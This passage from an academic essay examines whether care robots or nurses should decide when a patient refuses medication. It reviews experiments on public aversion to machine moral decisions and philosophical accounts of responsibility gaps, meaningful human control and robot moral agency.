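In Bigman and Gray's Study 1, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Some read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new model of car, and the others read that an autonomous computer program would. They then rated three statements from 1 to 5, on whether it was appropriate for the driver or program to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether it should be forbidden to. Bigman and Gray combined the ratings into a permissibility score, which was 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for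 the program.

The gap is large, but 2.80 is only a little below the middle of the scale, so on average these people were lukewarm about the program. A good part of the gap comes from how natural they found it for a driver to decide.

Bigman and Gray used the same score for other decisions. Cohen's *d* in the table is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

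| Decision in the story | People recruited | Human decides | Machine decides | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Risky operation on a child, who dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
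| Risky operation on a child, who recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

In the medical story, a car has hit a child who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. The gap is smaller here than for driving or parole, partly because participants were not very happy for the doctor to decide either.

People seem to object to machines making moral decisions even when they know the outcome is good. To test whether the objection comes from expecting machines to choose badly, Bigman and Gray told participants the outcome. In Study 5, 485 people read about a drone strike that either killed four children or killed the terrorist and slightly injured some bystanders. The better outcome raised the scores of both the officer and the computer, but the gap between them stayed about the same. The case of the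 recovering child in the last row of the table supports the same conclusion.

They suggest that people object because machines seem to lack a mind. Participants rated how far each decision-maker could think and plan, and how far it could feel things such as pain, fear and empathy. For feeling, the parole computer scored 1.20 out of 5 and the human committee 3.70. These ratings statistically accounted for some of the objection in the parole study and all of it in several others. But participants gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, so this does not establish that people object to a machine because they see no mind in it.

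Study 8 tested whether people would be more willing to let the medical computer decide if it seemed to have feelings. The 240 participants heard it speak in either a flat voice that denied having emotions or an expressive one that claimed to have them. The expressive voice raised the computer's score for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95, but the permissibility of letting it decide rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray consider the study inconclusive and suspect that a machine with apparent feelings unsettled some listeners.

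The premise that people object to machines making moral decisions therefore holds well when the decision is grave and the machine makes it alone. Bigman and Gray deliberately chose such decisions as the clearest cases of moral choice, and none of them resembles a decision about someone's evening tablet.

### When the patient refuses medicine

Two later groups of researchers used a story much closer to the tablet. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues set theirs in 2035. A patient refuses medication, and the supervising doctor has told the nurse, who is either a person or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse has information suggesting that the medicine is not strictly necessary, and either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor and accepts the refusal. Participants rated the nurse's action from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as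 whether it was morally right or inhumane.

In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, judged the robot about one point more harshly than the human nurse for using force, but judged the two alike for respecting the refusal.

The same pattern appeared in three larger experiments with 981, 267 and 500 people. It held whether the story described the nurse as competent or as constantly making mistakes, and whether the patient was alive or dead the next day. In the experiments that varied these details, the robot that used force scored 0.56 to 0.70 points lower than the human who did. Across all four experiments, the combination of robot and force explained only 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in scores that the other factors left unexplained.

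These findings do not contradict Bigman and Gray, who asked who should decide, while Laakasuo and colleagues asked how good the decision was. They point out that a child would be the wrong person to make many moral decisions, yet people would probably be lenient in judging a child who had to make one. People can likewise think that a robot should not make decisions about medicine and still approve when it leaves a patient alone.

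Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, removed the use of force from the story. In their version, Lena, who is either a nurse or a nursing robot, cares for a woman at home who has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the decision or that she does not accept it and the patient will have to take the medicine. The final sample was 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, recruited through social networks and acquaintances. Most of them found the story realistic.

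Whether Lena was a human or a robot made no measurable difference to how morally acceptable participants found her behaviour or how trustworthy they found her. Soares and colleagues had predicted that the human would score higher on both. The study was large enough to detect a gap about half the size of the one Bigman and Gray found for the successful operation. Participants did rate the robot as slightly less warm than the human, at 3.98 against 4.28 out of 7.

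The story may have helped the robot because, in every version, Lena follows medical instructions from an AI system. Participants who read about a human nurse were therefore also judging someone who took instructions from a machine, and a nurse acting on her own judgement might have scored higher. The evidence on trust is also mixed. Soares and colleagues report that Laakasuo's team had found human nurses more trustworthy than robots, regardless of how either handled the refusal.

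Lena's response to the refusal affected moral acceptance more than what she was. Acceptance was 5.16 when she respected the refusal and 4.54 when she insisted. In Laakasuo and colleagues' four experiments, whether the agent used force also affected the scores at least as much as whether it was a human or a robot, and far more in two of them. A designer who wants people to accept a care robot may gain more by having it respect refusals than by putting a nurse in charge of it.

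Soares and colleagues also found that acceptance and trust can move in opposite directions. People approved more of the Lena who respected the refusal, but they rated the one who insisted as more competent and more trustworthy (5.37 against 5.11). Their measure of trustworthiness combined "reliable", "sincere" and "honest", so it mixed reliance with trust. Perhaps participants thought a nurse who insists can be relied on to get the medicine taken. A design that raises acceptance may not raise trust.

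### Putting a person in charge

Even when a robot respects a refusal, the robot has made the decision. To find out whether people stop objecting when a human decides instead, an experiment has to include cases where a human does.

In Study 7, Bigman and Gray gave 100 people the story of the injured child and asked who should decide about the operation. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after hearing the computer's recommendation. Almost everyone wanted a human to decide, and most were happy for a machine to contribute, but about a third preferred to leave the machine out even though the doctor would have made the final decision. Bigman and Gray describe the study as relatively inconclusive, and it tested only one story with one small group.

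Laakasuo and colleagues' interviews with older people give some idea of what a person adds. An anthropologist read the story, in which a robot medicates a patient by force, to 30 residents of nine care homes in southern Finland. Their average age was 80. Most reacted with aversion or fear. Some thought force from a human nurse would be even worse, because she would know what she was doing. Many others said they could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons or appeal to her sympathy. A 91-year-old woman would not fully trust the robot and wanted "a person, whether a nurse or a doctor" behind it.

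Yet having a human doctor give the order does not seem to be enough for people to accept the robot. In their last experiment, Laakasuo and colleagues varied whether a human doctor or an AI had ordered the medication. People were no more lenient toward the robot when it carried out a human's order, and the gap between their judgments of the robot and the human nurse was about the same under either doctor. The robot still chose whether to obey, so the experiment does not test a robot that hands the whole decision over. It does suggest that people will accept a robot less readily if a nurse leaves it a standing order in the morning than if a nurse answers when the patient refuses.

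People also distrust a machine that gives moral advice even when a person makes the final decision. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first two, participants read about someone facing a moral dilemma and saw advice from either a human expert or an AI, worded identically in both cases. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and would have blamed a person more for following its advice. The effects were small to medium. Even participants who agreed with the AI expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human who had given the same advice.

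This seems to conflict with the finding that 64 people wanted the doctor to hear the computer's recommendation. The most likely explanation is that the advice was of a different kind. A recommendation about an operation can be taken as a medical forecast, whereas the AI in Myers and Everett's studies gave moral advice and cited an ethical principle. If so, people may welcome a robot that reports that the woman has missed two doses and is unsteady on her feet, but distrust one that tells the nurse she ought to insist.

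Leaving the decision to a human therefore appears to reduce the objection to the machine, but the evidence does not show that it removes the objection entirely. None of these experiments included the design at issue, in which the robot stops when the patient refuses and a nurse talks to the patient.

### Whether a better machine could win people over

Machine ethicists can fairly object that Bigman and Gray's first participants knew nothing good about the machine. In Study 9, 201 people read the success rates of a doctor and a computer, then chose between them for the child's case. When both had a 75 per cent success rate, only 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was 75, 72 per cent chose the computer.

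The preference for a human is evidently not fixed, but the computer's record helped only when people could compare the computer directly with the doctor. In a second version, 482 people each rated either the doctor or the computer, with a record of either 75 or 95 per cent. They rated the doctor at 2.94 and the computer at 2.49, and the record made no significant difference. A woman at home is in the same position, since she sees one robot and has no nurses' results to compare it with.

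A success rate is also easier to state for an operation, where the patient recovers or does not, than for a moral judgement. If the woman skips her tablet and sleeps well, that does not settle whether the robot was right to let her, because part of the question was how much say she should have. The 72 per cent voted for medical competence, and machine ethicists cannot simply count that as support for moral competence.

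Myers and Everett come closer to that in their final study, which compared four advisers with different patterns of moral judgement. In the story, an armed man has planted a bomb and tells an employee to kill one colleague at random to save the other five. In one variation the employee is a woman instead of a man, which should make no difference, and in another the killing would save about a thousand people. One adviser always approved of the killing, one always rejected it, one approved only when it would save a thousand, and one approved only when the employee was a woman.

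The 377 participants most trusted the adviser who always rejected the killing and least trusted the one who was swayed by the employee's sex. So erratic judgement reduces trust, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins would expect. But the adviser who responded to the number of lives also earned less trust than the one who always rejected the killing, although many ethicists would call that responsiveness a sign of moral competence. Nearly half of the participants picked the adviser who always approved the killing as the most likely to be an AI.

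That raises a difficulty for designs like the Andersons' Nao, which weighs duties against one another and changes its behaviour as the stakes rise. People may value firmness in a machine more than fine judgement. The comparison is limited, because refusing to kill is a much more basic commitment than refusing to send a reminder, and nobody in the study saw a machine explain how it had weighed the case.

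People accept AI more readily when someone else has already made the moral judgement and the AI only checks whether others comply. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) described companies that wanted to keep their sourcing or business practices ethical and had either an AI or a human executive, both with the same ethics training, check for violations. Among the 259 people analysed in the first experiment, those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the company's running shoes (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.26). A second experiment, with 396 Australian students, found the same for milk and T-shirts.

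The third experiment is the most useful here because it also measured whether people found the checking appropriate, using questions adapted from Bigman and Gray. Among 299 participants, the AI averaged 5.24 and the executive 4.21 on a measure combining appropriateness with willingness to use the bank in the experiment (*d* = 0.73). Participants also suspected the executive of ulterior motives more than they suspected the AI (4.36 against 3.02), which statistically explained part of the AI's advantage.

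Together with Bigman and Gray's results, this suggests that people object much more to a machine settling a moral question than to a machine applying the answer. That would favour robots that follow rules made by people, such as one that reminds the woman twice and then stops because she and her nurse agreed on it. But Nyilasy and colleagues' stories gave the human an obvious reason to ignore violations, by pointing out that executives' pay depended on profits or that violations would cost the company money. A nurse deciding whether to press a patient about a tablet rarely has such a motive. Checking a supplier's records is also different from making a frail person comply. Laakasuo's robot used force to carry out a doctor's instruction, and people condemned it for that more than they condemned a human nurse.

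### From stories to a robot at home

How far these findings apply to everyday care depends partly on whether the objection weakens when less is at stake. The gap between human and machine is very large for driving and parole, smaller for the operation, and absent in the story of Lena, where nobody uses force and nobody dies. The lower stakes may explain this pattern, but so may differences between the studies in country, wording and the question asked.

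People's distrust of machines on moral matters extends beyond decisions about killing. Myers and Everett's second study included two dilemmas with no killing. In one, an engineer has to choose between a week of building houses for charity and a week with her mother, who is lonely and housebound after an operation. In the other, a man wonders whether to give his savings to an effective charity abroad or towards a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants trusted the AI's advice less than a human's in these dilemmas, by about as much as in the dilemmas about killing.

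Whether people accept a care robot's behaviour may depend more on what it does to the patient than on how much is at stake. Laakasuo and colleagues cite work by Vanderelst and Willems in which people generally found it unacceptable for a care robot to violate a patient's autonomy, but their judgements varied with how ill the patient was and with whether the robot repeated a request or gave medicine forcibly. A robot that reminds a patient once too often is at the mild end of this range. People's reactions to life-and-death stories probably exaggerate how much they would mind such a reminder, and are a poor guide to the irritation that builds up over months of them.

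Most participants were also not the people who will live with care robots. The average age was under 40 in three of Laakasuo's four experiments and 42 in the other. Of the people who judged Lena, 44 per cent had looked after someone at home, but fewer than 12 per cent had needed such care themselves. The care-home residents in Finland were the exception, but many of them became so absorbed in the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse in the story was a robot.

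Another limit is the age of Bigman and Gray's data, which they collected in 2018 or earlier, before most people had talked to a chatbot. Myers and Everett found that people still distrusted machines on moral questions after ChatGPT's release, but did not establish whether that distrust had weakened.

These experiments give the least support to the claim that acceptance and trust rise with use, because participants did not use a robot. They rated a story once, within minutes of reading it. Someone who lives with a robot learns whether the nurse answers quickly, whether she listens and how often the robot calls her unnecessarily, and any of these could outweigh a first impression. What people say about trust also may not predict what they do. Myers and Everett describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which advice from ChatGPT affected people's moral judgements just as much when they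 knew it came from ChatGPT as when they believed it came from a person.

The rise in use could still be real. A woman who has twice spoken to a sensible nurse after refusing her tablet has better reason for trust than any story could give her. But those conversations give her reason to trust that nurse, not whoever is on call next month. They also don't show that the robot calls a nurse when it should, since she might never learn of the evenings when it misheard her.

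### Whether acceptance is a good reason

If people turn out to prefer care robots that leave moral decisions to a nurse, designers would have two good reasons to build them. First, a robot cannot help people who refuse to have it in the house, however well it reasons. Second, a person's wish to make decisions about her medicine with another person deserves some respect in itself. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would similarly let older people choose whether a machine or a nurse lifts them.

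Neither reason shows that the design is acceptable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that public acceptance does not make moral machines acceptable, and the same argument applies to the public's preference for a nurse. Acceptance can also come from resignation. A few of the Finnish residents who needed the most care were less troubled by forced medication than the others, and Laakasuo and colleagues report that they "supposed they would get used to anything". These residents had already lost part of their independence, and a care home that treated their calm as approval would be taking advantage of that loss.

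Trust can also be misplaced. A company could show a nurse's name and photograph on a robot's screen while giving her four hundred patients to watch. People would probably trust that robot more than one with a blank screen, but they would be wrong to, because she couldn't watch that many patients closely. The added trust is only worth having if the nurse has enough time and information to justify it, so the designer has to make sure she has both first.

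Finally, the conclusion of an argument from acceptance changes with public opinion. In Bigman and Gray's Study 9, a better success rate was enough to make most people choose the computer over the doctor. If patients came to prefer a robot's judgement about refused medicine to that of a tired nurse on a screen, the argument would support removing the nurse from the decision. Many people who now want a person to decide would still object, because they also want someone to be answerable for what happens to the patient.

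## Responsibility for what a robot does

Suppose a woman refuses her heart tablet, the care robot accepts her refusal without calling anyone, and by morning she is in hospital. Her family will want to know who decided to leave her alone, and why. If the robot decided, they may have nobody to question or blame.

An argument for leaving moral decisions to people starts from cases like this:

1. When a decision leads to serious harm, some person must be answerable for it.
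2. A robot cannot be answerable.
3. If the robot makes the decision, no person has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
4. So a person should make the decision.

Unlike the argument from acceptance, this one does not depend on how the public feels about robots. Its premise that robots cannot be answerable is also fairly safe for now. A robot can store a record of its calculations, but blame and punishment mean nothing to it. Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018), in *Lethal Military Robots*, quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey's remark that "[t]here is no way to punish a robot". Most of the dispute concerns the other two premises.

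### Matthias's responsibility gap

The claim that nobody has enough knowledge and control comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in a manual what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns his house down with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault.

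It is hard to hold anyone fairly responsible for what a learning machine does, because its behaviour goes on changing after it leaves the factory. Engineers cannot directly read what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from tests. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, and their designers must let them make mistakes in order to improve. Matthias imagines a robot pet, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO, which learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents told it to gallop. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody had enough control over the machine to be fairly held responsible.

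This covers too few robots to support the argument. A robot that reminds the woman twice and then stops doesn't leave the gap Matthias describes, because its designer knows exactly what it will do. The Andersons' Nao probably doesn't either, since people can read its principle and check it before the robot enters anyone's home. The gap would arise if a robot kept adjusting its response to refusals and learned, for example, that people take more tablets when it uses a sterner voice.

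Matthias does not conclude that a person should decide. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer and dismisses the idea of having an expert confirm each result, because the program is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. This objection applies less to a care robot, because it needs a nurse only when someone refuses and one nurse can cover many homes, though she will know less about each home as the number grows.

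He also describes a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would hold the technician responsible, because the technician could not see the hole or react in time. Putting a person in charge therefore closes the gap only if that person can find out what is happening and do something about it.

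### Tying responsibility to people

Some writers deny that a robot's independence can relieve people of responsibility. In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) object to treating a computer system as a moral agent separate from the people who design and use it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarize this as a demand to keep responsibility "tethered to humans". In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argue that the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even for an agent that can learn and modify itself. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* adds that if people release agents for which no human is responsible, they will have chosen to do without the practices that assign responsibility.

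The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also treats the matter as a choice. She thinks people could build machines as moral agents but should decide not to. In *Robots should be slaves*, she writes that robots are "fully owned by us" and that people set their goals, either directly or through the way the robots learn. She concludes that robots should have neither legal nor moral responsibility. The title refers to robots as instruments that serve people. Bryson warns that treating them as persons leads people to put responsibility in the wrong place, as a care company would if it told a family that the robot had made a mistake.

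Ownership is an awkward basis for responsibility in home care because the woman may own the robot herself, and it would be perverse to hold her responsible for its failure to call for help when she needed it. Bryson's other reason works better here, since the people who set the robot's goals decided how it would respond to a refusal.

These views support the premise that a robot cannot be answerable, but they undermine the premise that nobody else is answerable when the robot decides. If the designer stays responsible even for a robot that learns, the family can hold someone to account without a nurse making the decision. People can therefore remain responsible even when a robot handles refusals alone, provided its maker or the care service answers for the result.

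### Answering for the choice to delegate

In her doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) explains how these people could be responsible even for harm they did not foresee. One of her examples is a good care home whose manager, David, introduces robots that help residents stand up. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped to develop the robots, which adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The robot pulls too hard and wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

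Porter accepts that nobody may have had the usual knowledge and control at that moment, but she traces responsibility to the decision to delegate the task to the robot. David made part of that decision on site, and the people who designed and approved the robot made the rest. She distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. A harm is *attributable* to people if it is fair to judge them morally for it, and they are *blameworthy* only if that judgement goes against them. It does so if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their risk assessment, or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk. Tom's injury could therefore be attributable to David without being his fault.

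On Porter's account, the care service has to explain why it let a robot deal alone with refusals of a heart drug. That is a fair question, and a service that expects it may choose a safer arrangement. But the answer will concern a policy, because nobody considered whether this woman should have been left alone that evening. If being answerable means answering for the arrangement, Porter's account is enough and the robot may decide. A person has to decide at the time only if the family is owed an answer from someone who considered her case. The argument's first premise could mean either, and the claim that the family is owed such an answer needs its own defence.

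When designers, managers and regulators share responsibility, each can easily blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, weak testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed to the accidents, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

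One remedy is for somebody to accept responsibility in advance. Royakkers and Olsthoorn discuss a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a senior officer should do this for an autonomous weapon, and that an army should not deploy the weapon if no officer is willing. A care service could likewise ask a named director to accept responsibility for its robots in writing. The director would still not control what happens in each home, but Matthias's complaint about unfairness is weaker when the person held responsible volunteered and had the chance to inspect the robot first.

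### Legal liability

Under strict liability, the law can also make a company pay for harm that its product or activity causes, even if the company took every reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well. A legislature could therefore make the manufacturer or the care service pay for the woman's treatment whether a nurse or a robot had decided to leave her alone.

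How far this answers the argument depends on what people want from responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) cites a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes five gaps. After a harm, there may be nobody to give a public account of it, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay. Looking ahead, there may be nobody with a duty to make sure the machine avoids harm, and nobody who cultivates the habit of taking responsibility for it. Strict liability settles who pays and gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, but it does not put anyone on duty that evening who could notice that the woman is unwell. That gap matters most to her, because a person on duty might keep her out of hospital.

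### Tragic choices

Danaher rejects the assumption that someone should be answerable for every serious harm. His concern is tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and meeting one does not cancel the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she failed the one who died. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs, because choosing one side does not remove the other. A man who thinks he married on a Friday drops the belief once he learns that the date was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chooses Aruba, he may still regret missing New York.

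People cope with tragic choices, which have no good answer, by pretending there is no conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Living with the consequences sounds admirable, but others may unfairly blame the person who chose. Passing the choice on moves the distress to another person. Danaher's example is social media moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating a tragic choice to it could spare everyone. This works only if people don't then look for someone to blame, which is why Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps.

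He limits the claim to tragic choices. The machine must be reliable and take account of the moral trade-offs, and people must still make enough decisions themselves to stay practised. He admits that companies could use the argument to hide their own responsibility, and he wants open discussion of whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it.

When a woman refuses a tablet, the choice about what to do is not usually tragic in Danaher's sense. She may think she has already taken it, or it may be making her dizzy, and someone who talks to her can find out. If she understands the risk and still refuses, her health and her freedom do conflict, but as a competent adult she is the one entitled to decide. Danaher's argument fits better when two people need help at once and only one nurse is available to visit. He regards allocating scarce resources as a typical source of tragic choices.

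His point about distress also applies to the design that refers every refusal to a person. A nurse who handles only the difficult moments from hundreds of homes has a job similar to the moderators'. This is a reason to limit her workload and support her, but it hardly justifies letting a robot guess why the woman said no.

### The moral crumple zone

An operator may also take the blame for something she could barely influence. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

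Her cases include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on this model.

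Elish attributes part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when something goes wrong in the interaction between the two, only the pilot can officially have failed. A care company could write a similar specification for its robot. If the robot sent a prompt within thirty seconds of a refusal, it would have done its job, and whatever happened to the woman afterwards would look like the operator's error.

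Operators do not always get the blame. The press attributed the Therac-25 overdoses to the computer, and Elish suggests two reasons: the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had worked on the case for months before it became public. Her cases are a handful of famous accidents, and she attributes much of the misplaced blame to news coverage, which a refused tablet would rarely attract. The cases therefore can't establish how often blame is misplaced, but they show how it can happen, and this exposes a weakness in the argument from responsibility. A company can meet the demand for an answerable person by naming someone who is in no position to make the decision. That may be worse than having no one answerable, because it adds an injustice to the original harm.

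### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* is a better test than whether a person took part. People have such control when the system follows human reasons and a person can answer for what it does. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it more precisely. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person may only have to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set two conditions, both adapted from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions.

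The *tracking* condition requires the behaviour of the system, which includes the operators and their screens as well as the machine, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test for tracking by asking how the system would behave if the facts or reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was actually detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It fails the test because it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

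The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The condition is not met if these two kinds of understanding are split between people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame for it, since a person with both kinds of understanding has the means and the motive to step in.

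Neither condition requires a person to decide at the time or be nearby. The relevant reasons can be those of a designer or a legislator, and a person can meet the tracing condition before the system starts work. The premise that nobody has enough control whenever a robot decides is therefore too sweeping. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a good outcome, because a system can faithfully follow somebody's bad reasons.

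### A nurse in the room and a nurse with a prompt

In the first case, a nurse is visiting when the woman refuses her tablet. The robot stops, and the nurse asks what is wrong. The woman says she has felt dizzy since the dose went up. The nurse checks her blood pressure, leaves the tablet for now and rings the doctor.

The arrangement tracks the relevant reasons, because different facts would have led to a different result. If the woman had already taken her tablet, the nurse could have found the empty compartment in the pillbox. If she had simply been tired of reminders, the nurse could have explained the risk and respected her answer. The robot must stay stopped while the two talk, because if it resumed its reminders it would no longer be following the nurse's judgement.

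Tracing also holds if the nurse knows what the robot can and cannot do, and knows that the decision is hers. Her presence does not guarantee this. If she wrongly believes that the robot checks for double doses, she is like the commander who overestimates his weapon. She can also be present without paying attention, like the nurse who meets the wee-bot at the door.

Now suppose the nurse is at a desk in another town. She receives a message that a client has refused medication, with two buttons, "remind again" and "close". The message does not include the drug, the client's reason for refusing or the number of missed doses, and the nurse cannot speak to the client.

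Tracking fails here because the nurse sees the same message whether the woman is dizzy, confused or merely fed up, so she has no basis for responding differently. Even a conscientious nurse may press the wrong button. If the robot has misclassified the refusal as a request to wait, the nurse sees no message.

Tracing probably fails as well, because neither the nurse nor the designer has all the understanding that one person needs. The nurse knows that people will hold her to account, but she cannot tell what pressing "close" will do to this woman. The designer knows how little the message contains but assumes that the decision belongs to the nurse. If the woman ends up in hospital, the records will show that a qualified nurse closed the alert, which makes the nurse a likely moral crumple zone.

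A nurse is not automatically blameless when a robot's screen hides the name of a drug. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. If the nurse noticed the problem during training and said nothing, she bears some responsibility for what follows. A manager who ignored a complaint about it bears more.

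Even at a distance, the remote nurse could meet both conditions if she could see the drug and the recent doses, talk to the woman, and send someone to the house, and if she were trained in what the robot misses. Royakkers and Olsthoorn similarly say that operators of armed robots need both control over their decisions and a vivid awareness of what is at stake. Hearing the woman would help with the nurse's awareness, because people may feel less responsible for effects they do not experience directly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

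A robot with no operator that evening could be under better control than the one with two buttons. Suppose it carries only tablets that the woman can safely miss, reminds her twice because she and her nurse agreed on that, and keeps a record that the nurse reads each morning. Its behaviour follows their reasons, and the nurse understands its limits and is responsible for the arrangement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of solution when they suggest keeping self-driving cars in separate lanes, away from the cyclists they cannot handle safely. But it works only in situations that the nurse and the woman foresaw. If the woman refuses a harmless vitamin pill because she is having a stroke, the robot will remind her twice and record the refusal, and the nurse will not read about it until morning.

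## Whether a robot can make a moral decision

A more capable robot might avoid that mistake. It could notice that the woman's speech is slurred, conclude that her "no" is a symptom, and call an ambulance. Some philosophers would accept this as a moral decision. Others would say the robot had only reached the same answer as a moral decision would, as a calculator reaches a sum without understanding numbers.

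Writers disagree about whether a robot can make a moral decision partly because they use "moral agent" differently. Some mean a being that can be held accountable, while others mean anything whose actions can be good or evil. Under the first definition, an agent must meet demanding conditions, such as being conscious and acting for the right reasons.

### Consciousness and feeling

Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* describes two capacities that philosophers generally require of a moral agent. The first is free choice. A man does not choose his actions freely if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The second is knowing right from wrong, which includes understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, recognizing the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly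 in clear cases.

A care robot might manage much of the second capacity. It could recognise that a missed heart drug raises a question of harm and that a missed vitamin pill hardly does. Himma nevertheless thinks it reasonable to hold that both capacities presuppose consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. That is a good reason not to punish a robot but a weaker reason to deny that it can judge, because how people can sensibly treat it afterwards is separate from how it reached its answer.

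*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) gives feeling a larger role. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray a friend as people do, but without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of their tasks, and that neither algorithms nor moral zombies can be moral agents.

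Véliz argues that a being that cannot feel cannot value anything, and so cannot act for moral reasons. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. People draw on their own experience of pleasure and pain to imagine what they might cause, which Véliz calls an "internal moral lab". She concludes that Moor's explicit ethical agents and full ethical agents are one category, and that no machine without feeling will identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. The last claim is partly a prediction about performance, so it is easier to test than Himma's claim.

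Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that has every capacity they can give it except consciousness. She argues that it could still act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but she need not feel anything to believe it. People also apply the concept of pain to others without feeling the pain themselves. The robot could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects behaviour. Semler tests understanding using the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

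Véliz accepts that nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but Véliz thinks he can do so only because he knows what some pain is like. Semler replies that people cannot imagine how suffering feels to an octopus, yet they understand why causing it is wrong. Her example doesn't settle the question, because everyone who understands why this is wrong has felt some kind of pain. Semler concedes that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is partly speculative. Because of her objection, though, Véliz still needs to explain what a little first-hand pain adds to knowing all the facts about pain.

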